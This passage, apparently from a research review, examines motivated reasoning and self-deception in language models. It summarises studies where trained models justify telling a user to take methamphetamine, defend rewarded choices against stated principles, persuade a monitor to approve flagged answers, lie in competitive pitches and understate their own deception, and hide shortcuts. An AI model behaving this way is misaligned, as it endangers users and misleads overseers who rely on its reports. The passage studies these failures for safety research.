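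The result also depends on who decides whether a confession is accurate. A program that compares the confession with a log of the agent's actions rewards accuracy, but a judge that cannot check the facts can reward only a confession that sounds candid, which would be approval training again. A model might then learn to admit small faults convincingly and leave out the serious ones. In the study by Vaugrante and colleagues, the retrained models' descriptions of themselves improved much more than their conduct, which suggests a similar risk.

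For now, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a model's behaviour directly wherever possible. Where it isn't possible, they suggest using measurements from a similar model, or showing the model the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do. In their tests, answers to that question predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself, and they understated misconduct less.

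## Reasoning that defends a trained behaviour

A false belief about oneself can benefit its holder only while it survives contrary evidence. Suppose a coding agent is 90% sure that its program works, and then a test fails. If a failure is ten times as likely when the program is broken as when it works, the agent's confidence should fall to 47%. After three independent failures, it should be below 1%. An agent that explains away each failure, treating it as only 1.5 times as likely when the program is broken, would still be 73% confident after all three. People rationalise in a similar way when they take a test with the answers in front of them and credit the score to their own ability.

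Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours, by playing up support and playing down objections. Training could lead a language model to favour a flattering belief. If the model also learned to argue for that belief, it could keep the belief even when shown evidence against it.

### Justifying what users rewarded

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users gave high ratings for encouragement and others for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while advising everyone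 else properly.

The training involved no written reasoning. Afterwards, the researchers took a version trained with 10% of such users and had it reason in a private scratchpad before replying. One test case was a restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, who thought a small dose would get him through his shifts. When the notes described him as dependent on the therapist's guidance, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job, and told him to take it. It reasoned about the dangers of relapse and suggested other ways to stay alert when the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction.

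The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. To remove that excuse, the researchers wrote a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. In one reply, the model wrote, "The doctors are wrong, and I am right." In another, it misread the case and wrote that the doctors had warned that the user would die without the drug. One reply in 20 advised against taking the drug, the only time the researchers saw reasoning lead the model away from harmful advice. They named the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning).

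The misreading resembles Mele's second condition for self-deception, because the model had clear evidence and distorted it in favour of what training had rewarded. The excuses are flattering, since they present harmful advice as care. The reward was a stand-in for human approval, so the study comes closer than most to meeting the test of cause.

However, the scratchpad instructions told the model to state its goals, justify them, and keep asking why it held them. Williams and colleagues call this prompt "very extreme" and say they settled on it because the reasoning was otherwise shallow and vague. A model that must defend telling someone to take methamphetamine has few good arguments, whatever it believes. When the researchers asked the same model whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable, it said it never was. If the model believed its excuses, it did so only in some conversations,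 like the models that used a false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another.

Williams and colleagues speculate that the model learned arguments for persuading users and then used them in its private reasoning. This explanation resembles Mercier and Sperber's account of how people convince themselves.

### Written principles against a trained habit

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the pattern in more settings and tracked it during training. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B to reason before answering, and rewarded each copy for one kind of answer. They then tested each copy with a prompt that included a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed what they had rewarded.

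| Kind of question | Training rewarded | The principles called for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Complying | Avoiding harm |
| Gambles | The safe option | The risky option |
| Gambles | The risky option | The safe option |
| Payoffs | The smaller payoff now | The larger payoff later |
| Payoffs | The larger payoff later | The smaller payoff now |

Training lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of about 230 to 240 questions, and the best and worst answers became examples of what to do and what to avoid. In the harmful-requests setting, another copy of Llama scored compliance from 1 to 10. In the other four settings, a simple rule gave 1 for the rewarded choice and 0 for anything else. The researchers penalised badly formatted reasoning but did not otherwise reward or penalise its content.

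A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on about 60 new questions per setting, from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated. In all five settings, motivated reasoning increased steadily over the ten rounds as the models followed the principles less. One model took an immediate payoff although its principles favoured long-term value, and justified this by writing "I may not even need it in a year". Another wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so bring about change. Some of these arguments led a small monitoring model to approve answers that it had correctly flagged when it was not shown the reasoning.

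To check Gemini's ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from the eighth round of a single setting. Their scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When Howe and Carroll divided the scores into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80. This is good agreement, but the human rater knew what the study was looking for, and the check covered only one setting. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

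The design may have encouraged excuses, because in the gamble and payoff settings the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the principles, the models did so more often. Motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Some increase is hard to avoid, because a model that discusses a principle and then breaks it will usually write something strained in between.

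In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers used character training, rather than a prompt, to give models rules, and then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests. The models argued that their rules did not cover the requests. One reasoned, "The request is about crime, but not violence." But gpt-oss-20b, which had no character training, often gave no justification. Excuses may therefore appear mainly when a model still treats a rule as something it has to satisfy.

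### What the excuses protect

The models defended whichever choice training had rewarded, though neither taking money now nor waiting for it is flattering. If their reasoning had served to protect a prudent self-image, they should have defended the safe option and the later payoff more readily than the risky option and the immediate payoff. Howe and Carroll instead describe motivated reasoning as a way to reconcile two competing objectives, one from training and one from the prompt.

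The payoff and gamble results therefore fail the test of direction. They also show that this reasoning can arise without human approval, since a rule assigned the reward. Nobody asked the trained models whether they would accept the same argument from another model, so it remains untested whether they accept it only for themselves.

A general tendency to defend trained habits could still protect a self-serving error, though the defence would favour the agent only because the habit did. If approval training led an agent to habitually report "Fixed", the agent might defend that report even when a test failed, just as these models defended an early payoff.

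A favoured conclusion can also come from the prompt. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examined the reasoning of eight models with and without an instruction to pursue profit. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of cases either way. Without the instruction, they acknowledged the risk, dismissed it on financial grounds and reached a permissive conclusion in 6.4% of cases. This rose to 11.9% with a plain profit instruction and 11.2% with a more balanced one. The plain instruction also reduced the share of reasoning that used profitability as a reason to escalate the concern, for example because liability would cost more than an investigation, from 56% to 46%. Ignorance of the risk cannot explain these changes, but the models may only have been following the instruction to give profit more weight.

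### Human experiments repeated with models

If models had learned a general human habit of motivated reasoning from text, they should react as people do when given a reason to favour one side. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026) tested this by repeating four political studies, which originally involved 8,558 people, with ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law and learned where the parties stood on it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position.

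For each study, the researchers compared the models' average opinions across all conditions with people's, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. No model matched people closely. The highest value in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, and most were below 0.31. Many models also declined to give opinions, and only three of the ten answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons.

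This is evidence against a general human-like bias, but it does not contradict Howe and Carroll. The political studies work by reminding people of a loyalty they already have, and most of the tests gave the model no party to be loyal to. When Pate and colleagues added demographic details in one study, the models still did not match people, but a description in a prompt may create a weaker attachment than ten rounds of reward. The conditions also varied the strength of the arguments and the information provided, so a model could fail to match people for reasons other than motivation, such as reacting differently to a good argument.

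The essays about Putin are the main example of a model reproducing a human pattern, and Lehr and colleagues found much larger shifts in GPT-4o than psychologists usually find in people. But the human pattern is in doubt. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024) discusses a recent attempt by Vaidis and collaborators to replicate this kind of experiment in people, which failed, possibly because of its methods. If the effect is weak in people, GPT-4o's behaviour may match psychology textbooks more closely than it matches how people actually behave.

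### Excuses among competing agents

In the studies so far, the models defended their answers before or while giving them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents said about their own lies afterwards, and called some of it self-deception. The agents competed for contracts by pitching to a client, played by GPT-4o. Each agent's instructions listed its true abilities, which the client could not see. In one scenario, a junior developer needed 21 days to build a website that the client wanted in 14.

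After a session, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own strategy, but its network did not change. Some agents reflected without guidance, some were told to stay honest, and others were told that "Ethics are secondary to victory." An auditing model with access to the true abilities then identified the lies, and the researchers compared its findings with each agent's self-assessment.

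The agents that reflected freely or under the honesty instructions acknowledged all the deception that the auditor found. Under the instructions that encouraged deception, Gemini acknowledged 67% of it and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a conflict between safety training and the aim of winning leads agents to overlook their own deception.

The comparison between the groups counts against this explanation. Gemini also lied in 82% of its turns after reflecting freely, but acknowledged lying. Competition and frequent lying were therefore not enough to produce denials, which appeared only when the researchers had encouraged deception. An agent ordered to win at all costs may simply keep lying when asked whether it lied, but the denials would not have helped it win, since the client never saw them.

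The excuses the researchers quote show even less sign of false belief, because the agents admit the deception. Gemini called understating its budget "a necessary strategic move", and Kimi described its misleading statements as bluffing, a normal part of bargaining. Both had the facts right and disputed only how bad the conduct was. An agent might sincerely hold the convenient opinion that bluffing is not deception, but the study did not test whether any agent did.

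A decision would be better evidence, so researchers could let the winning developer schedule the work. If it believed its own pitch, it would plan to finish in 14 days. If it planned for 21 days or tried to hire help, it had kept an accurate estimate and used it.

### Whether the reasoning produces the answer

Most of these studies judge models by what they write, which may reveal little about how a model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll separate whether reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process behind the answer, from whether it is motivated, meaning that this process is biased towards a conclusion. A model could faithfully write out biased reasoning that it accepts, or write a careful argument that played no part in its decision.

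Models often seem to have an answer before they start to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict the final yes-or-no answers of five small models from their internal activity just before the reasoning began. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks, including judging whether a social interaction was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

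Cox and colleagues then pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer. The models often gave that answer and wrote reasoning to match. In one example, a model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models trained to reason at length also typically reach a stable answer well before their reasoning ends, and that the later steps do not change its probability.

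In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied probes directly to motivated reasoning. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and studied cases where a model's reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 whether the model would switch to the hinted option. After the reasoning, a probe identified which answers depended on the hint better than a language model that read the whole text. The early probe may partly detect doubt, since a model unsure of its answer is more likely to take a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use.

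The most effective hint was an answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply, which was more effective than an expert's suggestion. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding of attachment to a first answer. But that prompt also included a request to explain the reasoning, which encourages the model to defend the answer.

If a model settles on its answer before writing its reasoning, an excuse in that reasoning may do nothing to maintain a belief. The therapist model might have recommended the drug whether or not it wrote that the doctors were wrong. Its excuse would then be poor evidence of what it believed, and so would a frank admission written in the same way.

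Written reasoning can still affect what a model does. Cox and colleagues found that deleting the reasoning changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On one task, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. The models did not need their own reasoning to reach their original answers, but they often followed contrary reasoning when given it. Okcu and colleagues similarly changed a model's moves in a maze by copying in reasoning from another decision.

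A coding agent might write an excuse that played no part in its first decision and then act on it later. For example, it may note that a failed test is irrelevant, then read the note an hour later and skip the repair. Researchers could check for this by deleting the excuse partway through the task, or by replacing it with a plain statement that the test had failed. If the agent then went back to repair the code, the excuse had been influencing it partly as a belief would. This experiment would be less useful on a model that developers had penalised for writing excuses, because the model might stop writing them without behaving any better. In a small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, the model wrote less about its shortcuts but did not appear to take fewer of them.
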